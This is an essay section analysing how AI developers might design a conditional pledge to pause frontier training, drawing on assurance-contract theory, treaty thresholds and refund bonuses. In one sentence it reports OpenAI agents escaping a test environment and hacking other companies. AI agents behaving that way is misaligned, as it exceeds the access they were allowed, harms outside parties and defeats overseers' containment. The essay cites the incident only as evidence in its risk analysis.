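If the gain falls from 10 to 3 and the cost stays at 4, each developer ends up with −1 when all five sign. A developer would refuse to sign even if it were certain that the others would comply, so assurance is worth nothing to it. Changing the threshold doesn't help either, because a developer whose signature is pivotal gains 3 and bears a cost of 4 whether the pledge needs two developers or five.

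The pledge might still be very good for the world, since the 3 excludes the value of a delay to everyone else it would protect. But somebody would have to pay the developers on those people's behalf, or a government would have to compel them.

Whether developers are in this position depends heavily on how dangerous they think the race is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which, in any single round, two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each, and two who both develop safely get 1 each. Game theorists call this ordering *Deadlock*, and it contains no dilemma because both players prefer the unsafe outcome. The dilemma comes from the risk of losing everything, which builds up over the race for a player who develops unsafely. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always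 unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Joint safety is therefore the better outcome only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%. Two executives with the same revenue forecasts could disagree about whether joint safety is better if one put that chance at 5% and the other at 30%.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar dividing line, and a further one above it. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at the rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's. The result depends on the "effective hazard", which measures how dangerous it is to race:

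- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level with safety cannot sustain permanent restraint.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of the circumstances is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, where both firms prefer mutual restraint. If a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival races throughout, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races straight away. This difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing.

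A threshold pledge does the most good in that middle range. Where the hazard is low, developers are in the same position as those that gain only 3, and where it is high, they have reasons to hold back without a contract. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the best choice whatever the opponent does. It argues that racing isn't in an actor's own interest, because haste adds to the risks and makes opponents more likely to race too. If that is right, at least some of those racing are mistaken about their payoffs, and better evidence about the risks might change their behaviour more than a contract would.

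### The streetlight theorem

The main theoretical support for the plain assurance contract comes from Bagnoli and Lipman's streetlight game, in which the residents all decide at once how much to give. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that the game's equilibrium outcomes, excluding implausible ones, are exactly the *core*, the set of outcomes in which no group of residents could do better by making its own arrangement. If the light is worth more to the residents in total than it costs, they get it, they pay exactly its cost between them, and nobody pays more than it is worth to him. If it is worth less in total than it costs, they don't get it.

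Much depends on which equilibria count as implausible. Suppose the light costs 1 and two residents each value it at 0.6. Both giving nothing is a Nash equilibrium, because neither would pay the full 1 alone. To eliminate it, Bagnoli and Lipman first rule out contributions larger than the light is worth to the giver. Each resident then knows that the other will give at most 0.6, so a gift of less than 0.4 could never get the light built. He may as well give more, and the equilibrium in which both give nothing disappears. The same reasoning applies to the unanimous pledge with free signing, and in both cases it fails once there is a small cost. If a resident lost even a little by making an offer that failed, it would again be sensible to give nothing if he expected nothing from his neighbour.

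The theorem also assumes that the residents know one another's valuations, that the light is all or nothing, and that contributions can be of any size. A pledge to pause departs from all three assumptions to some degree, but its designer has some control over the size of contributions. In the example with a threshold of four, the total cost of compliance is 16. If developers could divide it freely, each of the five could bear 3.2 and end up with 6.8 before signing costs. Every developer would then be pivotal, because the total would be just enough, and they would not have to settle who stays out. For example, five companies might each pause for 4.8 months instead of four pausing for six. This works only if safety depends on the total number of months, which is doubtful when the fifth company would otherwise have trained straight through.

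### What if safety improves gradually?

Buterin and colleagues object to Tabarrok's claim that assurance contracts with a bonus are enough to fund public goods. They argue that his result requires the value of the good to jump at a single point. If the value rises smoothly, however steeply, the result fails, and the good may be badly underfunded. The dike in Tabarrok's story is useless until it is six feet high, while a real dike that is an inch short would still stop most floods, so a villager who goes home an hour early loses very little.

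Bagnoli and Lipman had found the same difficulty in an example with two streetlights. Two residents each value the first light at 1 and the second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and the pair costs 2.3, so buying both is efficient. To fund both, one resident must give at least 1.15. If he cuts his gift by 1, he loses only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to him. So a collector who buys as many lights as the money allows will not end up buying two.

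Whether safety improves gradually or all at once as developers sign a pledge depends on where the danger comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends only on how far the most capable firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. Restraint by a firm that is behind therefore has no direct benefit, and restraint by the leader helps only until another firm overtakes it. If all five developers have similar capabilities, most of the benefit comes when the last one signs.

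In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab instead adds its own share of the danger. In his illustration, three racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe during a period of rapid progress, and a common rule that slowed all of them drastically would cut it to 6%. His formula implies a chance of about 61% if one lab slowed to that pace and the other two carried on unchanged, and about 40% if two slowed. These figures are somewhat too high, because rivals in Gan's model would slow partway in response to a restraint this large. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so only the pattern matters. Each lab that slows reduces the risk, as the objection supposes, but the last one reduces it most.

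Suppose instead that the benefits are gradual, so that every developer gains 2 for each developer that complies, reaching the same 10 if all five comply. Complying still costs 4, and signing is free.

| Number that comply | Each complying developer gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6 | – |

Whatever the others do, a developer gains 2 by not complying, so without a contract nobody complies. But a pledge with a threshold of five still works in theory, because one refusal cancels everyone's duties and cuts the refuser's payoff from 6 to 0. The best reply to Buterin and colleagues is therefore that safety itself doesn't have to jump, because the contract can create the jump by releasing everyone when one signature is missing.

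The reply depends on whether the developers would abandon the pledge if the threshold were missed. If four have signed and the fifth refuses, the four get nothing by abandoning it and 4 each by complying anyway. They will be tempted to sign a new pledge with a threshold of four, and a fifth developer that foresees this will refuse and collect 8 instead of 6. The fourth developer can reason the same way, since the remaining three would still gain 2 each by complying. The process stops at three because two would gain nothing. Three developers then comply and two free-ride, which is better than no pledge, but the group's total gain falls from 30 to 18.

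A single closing date and a public promise not to reissue the pledge on weaker terms would make the threat to cancel more believable, though perhaps not by much. Bagnoli and Lipman dealt with their two streetlights by collecting contributions in rounds. Each round has its own target, and a round that falls short ends the sequence, so a resident who holds back a little money now can lose every later light. Developers could similarly pledge one month at a time, with the next month on offer only if enough of them sign again.

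The objection is also narrower than it may sound. Buterin and colleagues themselves call an assurance contract a natural solution for projects that are worth little until they are nearly fully funded, and they accept that it protects contributors if too few others join. A threshold can still protect a developer in this way when safety improves gradually, but stopping its rivals from free-riding is harder.

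### What to find out about real developers

An organiser first needs to know whether each developer values the joint result more than what it would give up by complying. The short stops by OpenAI and Anthropic are little evidence of how either company would value a six-month pause. A company's internal estimates of catastrophic risk, and of the revenue it would lose by waiting, would be better evidence if it shared them with the organiser in confidence. Its response to a pledge that takes effect only if every developer signs would also be better evidence, provided someone else had offered to pay the legal costs. A company that refused such a pledge could hardly blame the fear of acting alone.

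How much a lab loses by complying also depends on who stays out. Gan estimates that a racing lab would accept a month's delay only if it lowered cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, and 7.5 of those points come from the contest for commercial leadership. A lab doesn't fall behind in that contest if all the labs slow down together. So for a real developer, the loss of 4 in the example might be much smaller when all five comply and larger when one rival keeps training. Records of how many customers and staff a company lost when it delayed a model would help estimate the difference.

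Accident reports can help show whether each additional signatory to a pledge reduces the risk. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and, as Axios reported, hacked into at least two other companies. An accident like that starts inside one company, so each developer that tightens its testing removes some of the risk, whatever the others do. But if only the most capable model poses a danger, a single developer that continues can bring it about. A pledge on testing standards may therefore be worth having with three signatories, while a pledge on the size of training runs may need nearly every frontier developer.

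The organiser also has to know what the developers expect of one another, because with the same payoffs either everyone or nobody may sign. The organiser could privately ask each developer how likely it thinks each of the others is to sign, and ask its lawyers what signing would cost. If the answers resembled the example, with a cost of 0.5 and estimates of around 40%, a threshold of five would probably fail, but four might succeed.

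## Choosing who counts and where to set the threshold

"Four of the five" combines two rules, one for which developers the pledge counts and one for how many of them must sign. Treaty negotiators have been writing such rules for decades. According to *Flexible Integration*, only 9 of the 297 environmental treaties that the economist Scott Barrett listed in 2003 set no minimum level of participation. Companies are harder to count than countries because they can merge, split or move their work to a subsidiary within weeks.

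### A list of names

The simplest rule is to name the companies. It needs no data, and nobody can dispute afterwards whether a company belongs.

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 shows the danger of combining such a list with unanimity. It cannot enter into force until 44 particular states have ratified it. These states had nuclear research or power reactors during the negotiations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. Thirty years later, nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga recently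 became the 179th party, but ratifications from outside the 44 cannot replace the missing ones. The treaty's supporters can do little except make requests, as in a joint declaration on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that urges the nine to ratify "without further delay" and invites those that have not signed to attend meetings as observers.

A rule of four in five would have required 36 of the 44 states to ratify, and that many had done so until Russia withdrew its ratification. It is unclear how much a test ban without the United States and China would have been worth. The treaty has still been of some use without entering into force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that a return to testing would "erode decades of restraint", which suggests that states can largely follow a norm that never became binding.

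A list of named developers can also go out of date. One written in 2022 would have left out xAI, which did not yet exist. A listed company could also sign and then train its next model through a sister company, so the pledge has to cover affiliates and successors. If two of the five developers merge and the pledge still needs four signatures, all four remaining companies must sign, which gives each an unintended veto. Counting the merged company as two signatories avoids this but gives it twice the weight of the others.

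### A headcount

The pledge could take effect once any four companies that meet a definition of a frontier developer have signed, rather than naming the companies in advance. New companies could then join without an amendment. But the companies that give up least are the easiest to sign up, and a loose definition would let four minor developers trigger a pledge that doesn't bind the leading ones.

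*Ratification quotas in international agreements* (Kohnz, 2006) reports that the whaling convention required ratification by six of its 14 signatories, including the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. A pledge could similarly require four of the five developers, including the two with the best models. Either of those two could then veto the pledge, while none of the other three could do so alone. Giving the leaders vetoes makes sense if the pledge would achieve little without them, but they would also know exactly how much they could demand for joining.

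### A share of compute or revenue

A designer can weight signatures by the size of the signer. Under Article 16 of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the protocol could take effect only once at least 11 parties accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals had ratified it. It took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the article allowed.

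The Kyoto Protocol on climate change used a similar double test. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 55 parties, including enough of the industrialised countries in the convention's Annex I to cover 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions (UN Treaty Collection, *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*). The United States accounted for 36% of those emissions and Russia for 17%, the Sun Journal reported. At first, neither could block the treaty alone, because the rest of the group could still pass 55%. After President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, the remaining countries accounted for 64%, so Russia, like any country with more than 9%, could block the treaty by staying out.

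The same arithmetic works for any weighted threshold. A remaining party has a veto if its share is larger than 100% minus the sum of the threshold and the share of those who have already refused. Refusals can therefore create new vetoes, which a designer will miss by checking only the case where everyone else signs.

Russia made use of its position. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said this would speed up ratification of Kyoto. Russia handed over its ratification that November, and UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* reports that this took the treaty past its threshold. The treaty entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after negotiators adopted it. A developer in Russia's position could ask for a weaker safety standard or an exemption for a model it was about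 to train.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 also required 55 parties and 55% of emissions, but it counted the whole world's emissions, and it took effect in less than a year. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold, because Paris lets each country set its own target, which made it easier to ratify than Kyoto, which fixed the targets in the treaty.

Measurement is harder for AI developers. Companies rarely publish how much computing power, or *compute*, they use for training, and they can rent more of it abroad or attribute it to another project. Listed companies report revenue in their accounts, but may not separate AI from advertising or shopping. Montreal and Kyoto both used a year that had already ended, so that no country could change its share by changing its behaviour. A pledge could also use last year's figures, but it would then miss a company that has just bought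 many chips.

Weighting also affects who will sign. Chen and colleagues give an example of a project that needs a total of 12. Ten small parties could contribute 2 each, five large ones could contribute 5 each, and every party gets back 35% of whatever the group contributes to a successful project. Six small parties or three large ones can fund it, but no stable group contains both sizes. A large party recovers its 5 only if the total is at least 14.3, and at that total any small party could withdraw without causing the project to fail. So a pledge weighted by compute might attract a few large developers while the smaller ones wait for them to meet the threshold.

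### A capability score

The organiser could also count every developer whose best model scores within a set distance of the highest score. This criterion fits the pledge's purpose most closely, since a model that was cheap to train can still be dangerous.

It requires every developer to take a common test, as Microsoft did when it scored its model on OpenAI's data. A company could still try to avoid being counted by keeping its best model private or training a model to do badly on the test. A voluntary pledge doesn't bind a company that refuses to sign, but if the company counts towards the total, its refusal makes the threshold harder to meet. A developer that plans to free-ride would therefore rather not be counted.

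A relative score measures distance from the best model, and outsiders keep improving while the signatories pause. If the organiser keeps recalculating the score, the signatories could fall outside their own definition of the frontier. It is safer to run the test shortly before the closing date, publish the resulting list, and leave it unchanged until the pledge ends.

The rules also differ in how they treat companies that don't fit neatly. An *open-weight* model is one that anyone can download and run.

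| Rule | New entrants | Mergers | Chinese developers | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Missed until someone amends the list | Can turn a threshold into unanimity | In or out by choice | In or out by choice |
| Headcount | Can sign if they meet the definition | Reduce the number available to sign | Can sign, but the pledge may take effect without them | Can sign, but the pledge may take effect without them |
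| Share of compute | Missed if they train efficiently | Combined share may create a veto | Hard for outsiders to measure | Counted by training, however many people use the model |
| Share of revenue | Missed until they have sales | Combined share may create a veto | Parent companies' other businesses distort the figure | Nearly invisible, because the downloads are free |
| Capability score | Counted once their models are good enough | The better model represents both | Counted if outsiders can test the model | Easy for anyone to test |

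### Where the law draws the line

An organiser could avoid some of these arguments by borrowing a definition from a law. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It becomes a *large* frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

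The European Union's AI Act classifies models instead of companies. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, such as its capabilities or number of users. California's rule is easier to apply to a pledge because a pledge needs a list of companies. The Commission's discretion is better for catching a capable model trained with little compute, but a voluntary pledge has no equivalent body to make that decision.

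One such model is DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, which DeepSeek presented as comparable to leading closed models. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of its parameters for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the European threshold and 3% of California's.

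California's revenue test partly answers one objection to any slowdown in frontier AI development. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would protect incumbents, because new companies could not carry the burdens that established ones can. A revenue test exempts a start-up from the heavier duties, and a voluntary pledge imposes no duties on a company that doesn't sign. The objection has more force if customers or governments start treating a signature as a licence to operate.

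### Three rules and four developers

The choice of rule matters most for borderline companies. The commenter who wanted xAI included in the researchers' walkout based that view on scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The table uses the index's May 2026 scores and applies three rules: a list of the developers that signed the September accord, a score within five points of the best, and California's revenue figure alone.

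| Developer | Score, May 2026 | On the accord's list | Within five points of the best | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 160 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 155 | Yes | Yes, just | Yes |
| xAI | 154 | Yes | No | Yes, counting affiliates |
| DeepSeek | Latest model not yet scored | No | Unknown | No published accounts |

The score rule leaves out xAI by one point, and none of the three rules clearly includes DeepSeek. These scores are seven months old, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so a real pledge would need new tests.

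Five points is an arbitrary cutoff, and it would be better to base the cutoff on how much a developer could catch up during the pledge. The commenter assumed that the leading models' scores rise by 13.6 points a year. A developer improving at that rate would close a 6.8-point gap in six months if the leaders did not improve. A six-month pledge should therefore count at least every developer within about seven points of the best, which would have included xAI.

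### How high to set it

A high threshold protects the signatories, since they are not bound unless nearly everyone joins, but it gives each developer more power to hold out. A low threshold is easier to reach but may leave strong rivals outside. Kohnz analyses this choice for countries each deciding whether to stop polluting. Her model has the same structure as the earlier example in which safety improves gradually. In that example, every developer gains 2 for each one that complies, and each gives up 4 to comply.

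Suppose each developer has a one-in-five chance of being reluctant, meaning that complying would cost it more than 4. Each developer knows its own cost before deciding whether to sign, but not the others' costs. The best threshold then depends on how far above 4 a reluctant developer's cost is.

Even if complying would cost a participant 9, it will sign a pledge that requires all five participants, because it gains 1 if everyone complies and 0 if the pledge fails. With a threshold of five, everyone signs. A lower threshold would only let someone avoid complying, so Kohnz's answer for this case is a quota of 100%.

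A developer will never sign if complying would cost it 12. A threshold of five then succeeds only when all five developers are willing, which has a probability of about 33%. A threshold of four raises the probability to 74%. Willing developers still sign at that threshold because a signature is pivotal 41% of the time, which gains the signer 4, and unnecessary another 41% of the time, which loses it 2. A threshold of three would be too low because a signature would be unnecessary 82% of the time and pivotal only 15% of the time, so a willing developer would do better not to sign and to hope that enough others do.

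In this case Kohnz finds that the best threshold is four, the lowest that still gives willing parties a reason to sign. The group's expected gain is about 19.7 with a threshold of four, compared with 9.8 with five. If each developer had only a 50% chance of being willing, the lowest workable threshold would be three, because any one signature would be redundant less often.

These results assume that all parties decide at the same time. Kohnz finds that if they decide one after another and some will never join, the expected total falls, because a willing party can learn from earlier decisions that it may safely stay out.

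Before choosing between a threshold of four and one of five, the organiser should find out whether the most reluctant developer would sign if the pledge could not take effect without it. The developer's public statements are a poor guide, because a company that wants concessions has good reason to act as if it will never join.

### Letting the developers choose

The organiser could let the developers set the threshold. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models this for countries in three stages. The countries agree on a minimum number of signatories, each then decides whether to sign, and finally they choose their policies. In equilibrium, they agree on a minimum that is met even though some of them do not sign. The paper uses this result to explain why countries often accept a minimum even when they do not intend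 to sign.

The gradual example shows why a free rider would do so. A developer that expects to be the one left out gets 8 under a threshold of four, but only 6 from a pledge that all five must sign. It therefore has reason to argue for a threshold of four and to present this as serving the public interest, so its support is not evidence that it will sign.

Bargaining power can make this worse. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) finds that a country with a strong negotiating position may secure a rule that lets it stay out, even though full participation would be efficient. Among AI developers, the leader might be best placed to do this, and its absence would do the most damage.

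Real negotiators seem to have preferences close to those the theory predicts. Kesternich (2016), in *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements*, surveyed delegates to climate talks. Those from small countries with little bargaining power tended to want many members, while those from industrialised countries favoured a small group of the largest emitters. Delegates from countries in transition preferred emissions thresholds low enough for a treaty to take effect without their countries signing. The survey recorded what delegates said they wanted, which may differ from what they would accept.

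Developers might agree more easily on a threshold for training runs that begin next winter than on one for runs that begin next month, because everyone can already see whose run the earlier threshold would stop. In Kohnz's model, the countries settle the quota before any of them knows its own costs, so they all want the same one. Developers can't fully recreate those conditions, since each knows roughly where it stands today, but they don't know who will be ahead in a year.

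### How long could a pledge last without the outsiders?

A pledge that leaves out strong developers can still work for a while if they are far enough behind. If the signatories stop and the outsiders continue at their previous pace, the best model in the world does not improve until an outsider catches up. The outsiders' lag therefore roughly limits how long the pledge can hold back the frontier.

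Meta and xAI were estimated in May to be two to five months behind the leading developers, so a six-month pause without them would probably have failed before it ended. A September essay proposing a pause modelled on the Iran nuclear deal put open-weight models six to eight months behind the leading closed ones, but cited no measurements. If that figure is right, a six-month pledge could just about work without the open-weight developers, including the Chinese companies that publish their models, though the signatories would resume with a lead of at most two months. By the end of a year-long pause, the outsiders would have been ahead for four to six months.

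Several things could lengthen or shorten that limit. The estimates compare released models, but the leaders may have better ones that they use only internally. Some of the progress behind the frontier also comes from *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the September essay describes Chinese companies as heavily dependent on it. If the leaders stop producing stronger models, those companies will run out of better models to copy. But outsiders could catch up faster by hiring idle researchers, buying more chips, or learning methods that leak from the signatories.

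The alternative is to bring Chinese developers in. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls." He treats this as work for governments, and a Chinese company is unlikely to sign an American pledge unless its government at least tolerates it. Controls on technology exports could lengthen the Chinese lag, which would give American signatories more time to wait. They could also make Chinese companies suspicious of a pledge that would stop them just as they were about to catch up.

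The Kyoto Protocol offers a compromise, though not an encouraging one. China joined without an emissions target, and its emissions did not count towards the 55% threshold. This made the treaty easier to bring into force but left a very large emitter with no limit on its emissions. An American pledge could similarly treat Chinese companies as observers, who would receive the safety results but not count towards the threshold. If Chinese companies were a year behind American ones, for example, the pledge would then have to last less than a year.

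### Staged thresholds

With a single threshold, one signature can decide whether all the duties apply or none do. The designer could instead let the duties grow with the number of signatories. For example, suppose each signatory must pause for two months if three sign, four months if four sign, and the full six months if five sign. Suppose also that the burden and benefit of a pause are proportional to its length.

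| Number that sign | Length of the pause | Each signatory gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | None | 0 | 0 |
| Three | Two months | 0.67 | 2 |
| Four | Four months | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| Five | Six months | 6 | – |

If the fifth developer stays out, the other four pause for four months and it gets 5.33. If it signs, all five pause for six months and it gets 6. The fourth developer would likewise go from 2 to 2.67 by signing, and the third from 0 to 0.67. If signing is free, a developer therefore never does worse by joining, and it gains 0.67 if at least two others sign.

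Staging also reduces the damage a holdout can do. If one developer refuses, the other four still pause for four months, and the holdout loses something by refusing, because its signature would have lengthened everyone's pause. If each developer has the same one-in-five chance of being unwilling to sign on any terms, the expected gain is about 17.6, a little below the 19.7 from a plain threshold of four. But developers don't need to guess correctly about one another to get it.

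The margin of 0.67 is thin, and a signing cost of 0.5 would use up most of it. The scheme also depends on the four signatories pausing for only four months if the fifth stays out. Each would get 4 instead of 2.67 by pausing for the full six, so they would still be tempted to go ahead without the holdout. The same temptation undermines a plain threshold of five, though it is weaker here.

Assuming proportional benefits is also a strong assumption, and it fails if only the most capable model is dangerous. In that case, the stages could require different kinds of commitment instead of commitments of different lengths. Three signatories might share their safety test results, four might adopt common testing standards, and only a pledge with all five, or with the leaders among them, would limit training.

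## How a refund bonus changes the decision to sign

When a pledge has a threshold but no refund bonus, a developer that doubts its rivals will sign has a reason to refuse, because signing costs something and the pledge may fail. A refund bonus removes that reason by paying the developer if it signs and too few others do.

### Tabarrok's model

Tabarrok describes a game in two stages. An entrepreneur first decides whether to offer a contract to *N* people. If he does, each of them accepts or rejects it without knowing what the others will do. The contract sets a threshold *K* and two payments, *F* (for "fail") and *S* (for "succeed"). If fewer than *K* people accept, the entrepreneur pays *F* to each person who accepted. If *K* or more accept, each person who accepted pays him *S*, and he builds a public good worth *V* to each of the *N* people.

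| | Fewer than *K* accept | *K* or more accept |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who accepts gets | *F* | *V* − *S* |
| Someone who rejects gets | 0 | *V* |

Tabarrok solves the game backwards. Suppose *V* is larger than *S*. While fewer than *K* people have accepted, anyone who has rejected would do better to accept, since he would get *F*, or *V* − *S* if he were the *K*th to accept. Once *K* people have accepted, nobody else wants to join, because he would be paying for something he will get free anyway. None of the *K* wants to leave, because the contract would then fail and he would get nothing. In equilibrium, exactly *K* people accept.

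If *S* is larger than *V*, the same reasoning implies that only *K* − 1 people accept. They collect *F*, and nobody else is willing to complete the group.

The entrepreneur works this out before making an offer. He sets *S* slightly below *V*, so that he never has to pay *F*, and he sets *K* equal to *N*, so that everyone pays him. In the earlier case of ten people who each value an $800 project at $100, he could charge each person just under $100 and keep nearly $200. Tabarrok expects competition between entrepreneurs to push the charge down towards $80.

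Requiring everyone to accept also makes accepting a dominant strategy. A single rejection prevents the public good from being provided, so a person who rejects the contract always gets 0, while a person who accepts gets either *F* or *V* − *S*, both positive.

### Adding a bonus of 1

In the five-developer example, *V* is the gain of 10 and *S* is the cost of 4, although nobody receives the 4. Suppose a sponsor promises each signatory a bonus of 1 if the pledge fails. After the signing cost of 0.5, one developer's payoffs are:

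| How many of the other four sign | Threshold of five: it signs | Threshold of five: it refuses | Threshold of four: it signs | Threshold of four: it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Three | 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Four | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 10 |

With a threshold of five, signing is better in every row, so a developer no longer needs any confidence in its rivals, whereas before it had to be at least 54% confident in each of them.

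The bonus has to be larger than the signing cost to have this effect, though in theory any excess is enough. A bonus slightly below the signing cost still helps. With a bonus of 0.4, a developer that signs a failed pledge loses 0.1, so everyone refusing is still an equilibrium, but the confidence a developer needs that each rival will sign falls from 54% to about 37%.

With a threshold of four, signing isn't dominant, because a developer that expects the other four to sign does better by staying out. But universal refusal is no longer an equilibrium, because a developer can gain 0.5 by signing when nobody else does. The only equilibria in which no developer chooses at random are the five in which exactly four developers sign.

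Without the bonus, a developer that is unsure whether its rivals will sign should sign if it gives each of them between about a 32% and an 83% chance of signing. With the bonus, it should sign at any chance up to about 83%. The bonus therefore stops developers from holding out for fear that the others won't sign, but does almost nothing to stop them from holding out in the hope that the others will sign anyway.

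Suppose the developers can't settle who stays out, so each signs with the same probability. In equilibrium with the bonus, that probability is about 83% and the pledge succeeds about 81% of the time, compared with 79% in the better of the two equilibria of this kind without a bonus. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a similar game, in which a buyer needs several owners to sell and an owner who holds out can earn more. In that game, too, the bonus eliminates the equilibria in which the project is certain to fail, and makes success more likely when the owners choose at random.

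Signing is a dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever a company's rivals do, only when the threshold is five. An organiser who told a company's board the same about a threshold of four would be wrong. Economists use the term "dominant assurance contract" more loosely. Lattimer and Zubrickas (2023), in *Refund bonuses and revenue equivalence*, apply it to any contract with a positive bonus, and Tabarrok now treats it as another name for the refund bonus mechanism.

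Tabarrok gives one exception, which is that accepting is dominant at any threshold if only those who accept can use the good. A pledge could reserve some benefits for its signatories, such as the results of shared safety research. In the example, signing would be dominant with a threshold of four if more than 4.5 of the gain of 10 went only to signatories. That seems a lot to expect, because the main benefit is a lower chance of disaster, which the fifth developer gets without signing.

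### Why the sponsor might pay nothing

If a pledge needs all five developers and all five sign, it succeeds and the sponsor owes nothing, which is why Tabarrok compared the bonus to a bank deposit guarantee. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk, says that in practice sponsors have had to pay about a third of the time, so the theory's assumptions matter.

The sponsor has to know what the developers stand to gain. Tabarrok's entrepreneur knows this value, *V*, and sets his charge below it, so he never makes an offer that people would prefer to see fail. The sponsor of a safety pledge can't look up how much a company's executives value a safer industry.

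The developers must believe that the sponsor can and will pay. A developer that saw only a 40% chance of getting the bonus would value it at 0.4, which is less than its signing cost. Tabarrok assumes that the contract is enforceable and that the entrepreneur pays for the same reason that lotteries pay out prizes after selling the tickets. With a threshold of five, the sponsor can owe at most four bonuses, so it could reassure the developers by setting aside 4 in advance.

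There must also be no side deals. A company that would lose from a slowdown, such as a chip supplier, could pay one developer to refuse. That developer would give up 5.5 by refusing, so any larger payment would make the pledge fail, and the sponsor would then owe bonuses to the other four. With a threshold of four, the supplier would have to pay two developers to refuse.

The developers could also agree to make the pledge fail, with four signing and sharing their bonuses with the fifth. At a bonus of 1, they would have only 2 to share after signing costs, compared with 27.5 if the pledge succeeds. Failure becomes more profitable than success once the bonus reaches about 7.4, so a sponsor offering that much could end up paying the developers to make the pledge fail.

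### When the pledge is worth less than it costs

With a gain of 3 instead of 10, and the same threshold of five and bonus of 1, a developer that signs gets 0.5 if the pledge fails and −1.5 if it succeeds. A developer that refuses gets 0.

This is Tabarrok's case in which *S* is larger than *V*. Four developers sign, the pledge fails, and the sponsor pays four bonuses totaling 4. Half of that covers the developers' signing costs, and they keep the other 2. None of the four wants to withdraw, since each is 0.5 better off than if it had refused, and the fifth won't sign because it would lose 1.5.

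The four signatories are *bonus hunting*, which means signing in the hope that the pledge fails and they collect the refund bonus. A commenter on *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem* worried that people who didn't care about a public good would pledge for the bonus, and might sabotage the contract to get it. A developer could do this while appearing respectable, by signing in public and then objecting to the wording, expecting the objections to drive away a rival.

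Bonus hunters can also misjudge one another. If the five can't agree on who stays out, and each signs with the same probability, that probability is about 71% in equilibrium. All five would then sign about 18% of the time, triggering a pledge that none of them wanted and that each would have a reason to break from the first day.

A refund bonus can persuade a developer that doubts enough rivals will sign, but not one that expects to be worse off if the pledge takes effect. Developers receive the bonus only if too few of them sign, so it doesn't offset what they would give up under a successful pledge.

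A sponsor can't tell from the number of signatures which problem a failed pledge had. Suppose four developers would gain 10 from success and one would gain 3. The four sign, the fifth refuses, and the sponsor again pays four bonuses, this time to companies that wanted the pledge. A threshold of four would have succeeded with these developers. The sceptic would refuse, so the other four would each be pivotal and would not have to settle who stayed out. If all five gained only 3, no threshold would help.

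### Paying for success instead

To get developers that gain only 3 to sign, a sponsor has to pay them when the pledge succeeds. Each has a net loss of 1.5 if it succeeds, so a subsidy of 2 would leave the developer 0.5 better off. The table shows what happens with a threshold of five.

| What the sponsor offers each signatory | If success is worth 10 to each developer | If success is worth 3 to each developer |
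|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All sign or none do | None sign |
| A bonus of 1 on failure | All sign; the sponsor pays nothing | Four sign; the sponsor pays 4 |
| A subsidy of 2 on success | All sign or none do; the sponsor pays 10 if they sign | All sign or none do; the sponsor pays 10 if they sign |
| Both | All sign; the sponsor pays 10 | All sign; the sponsor pays 10 |

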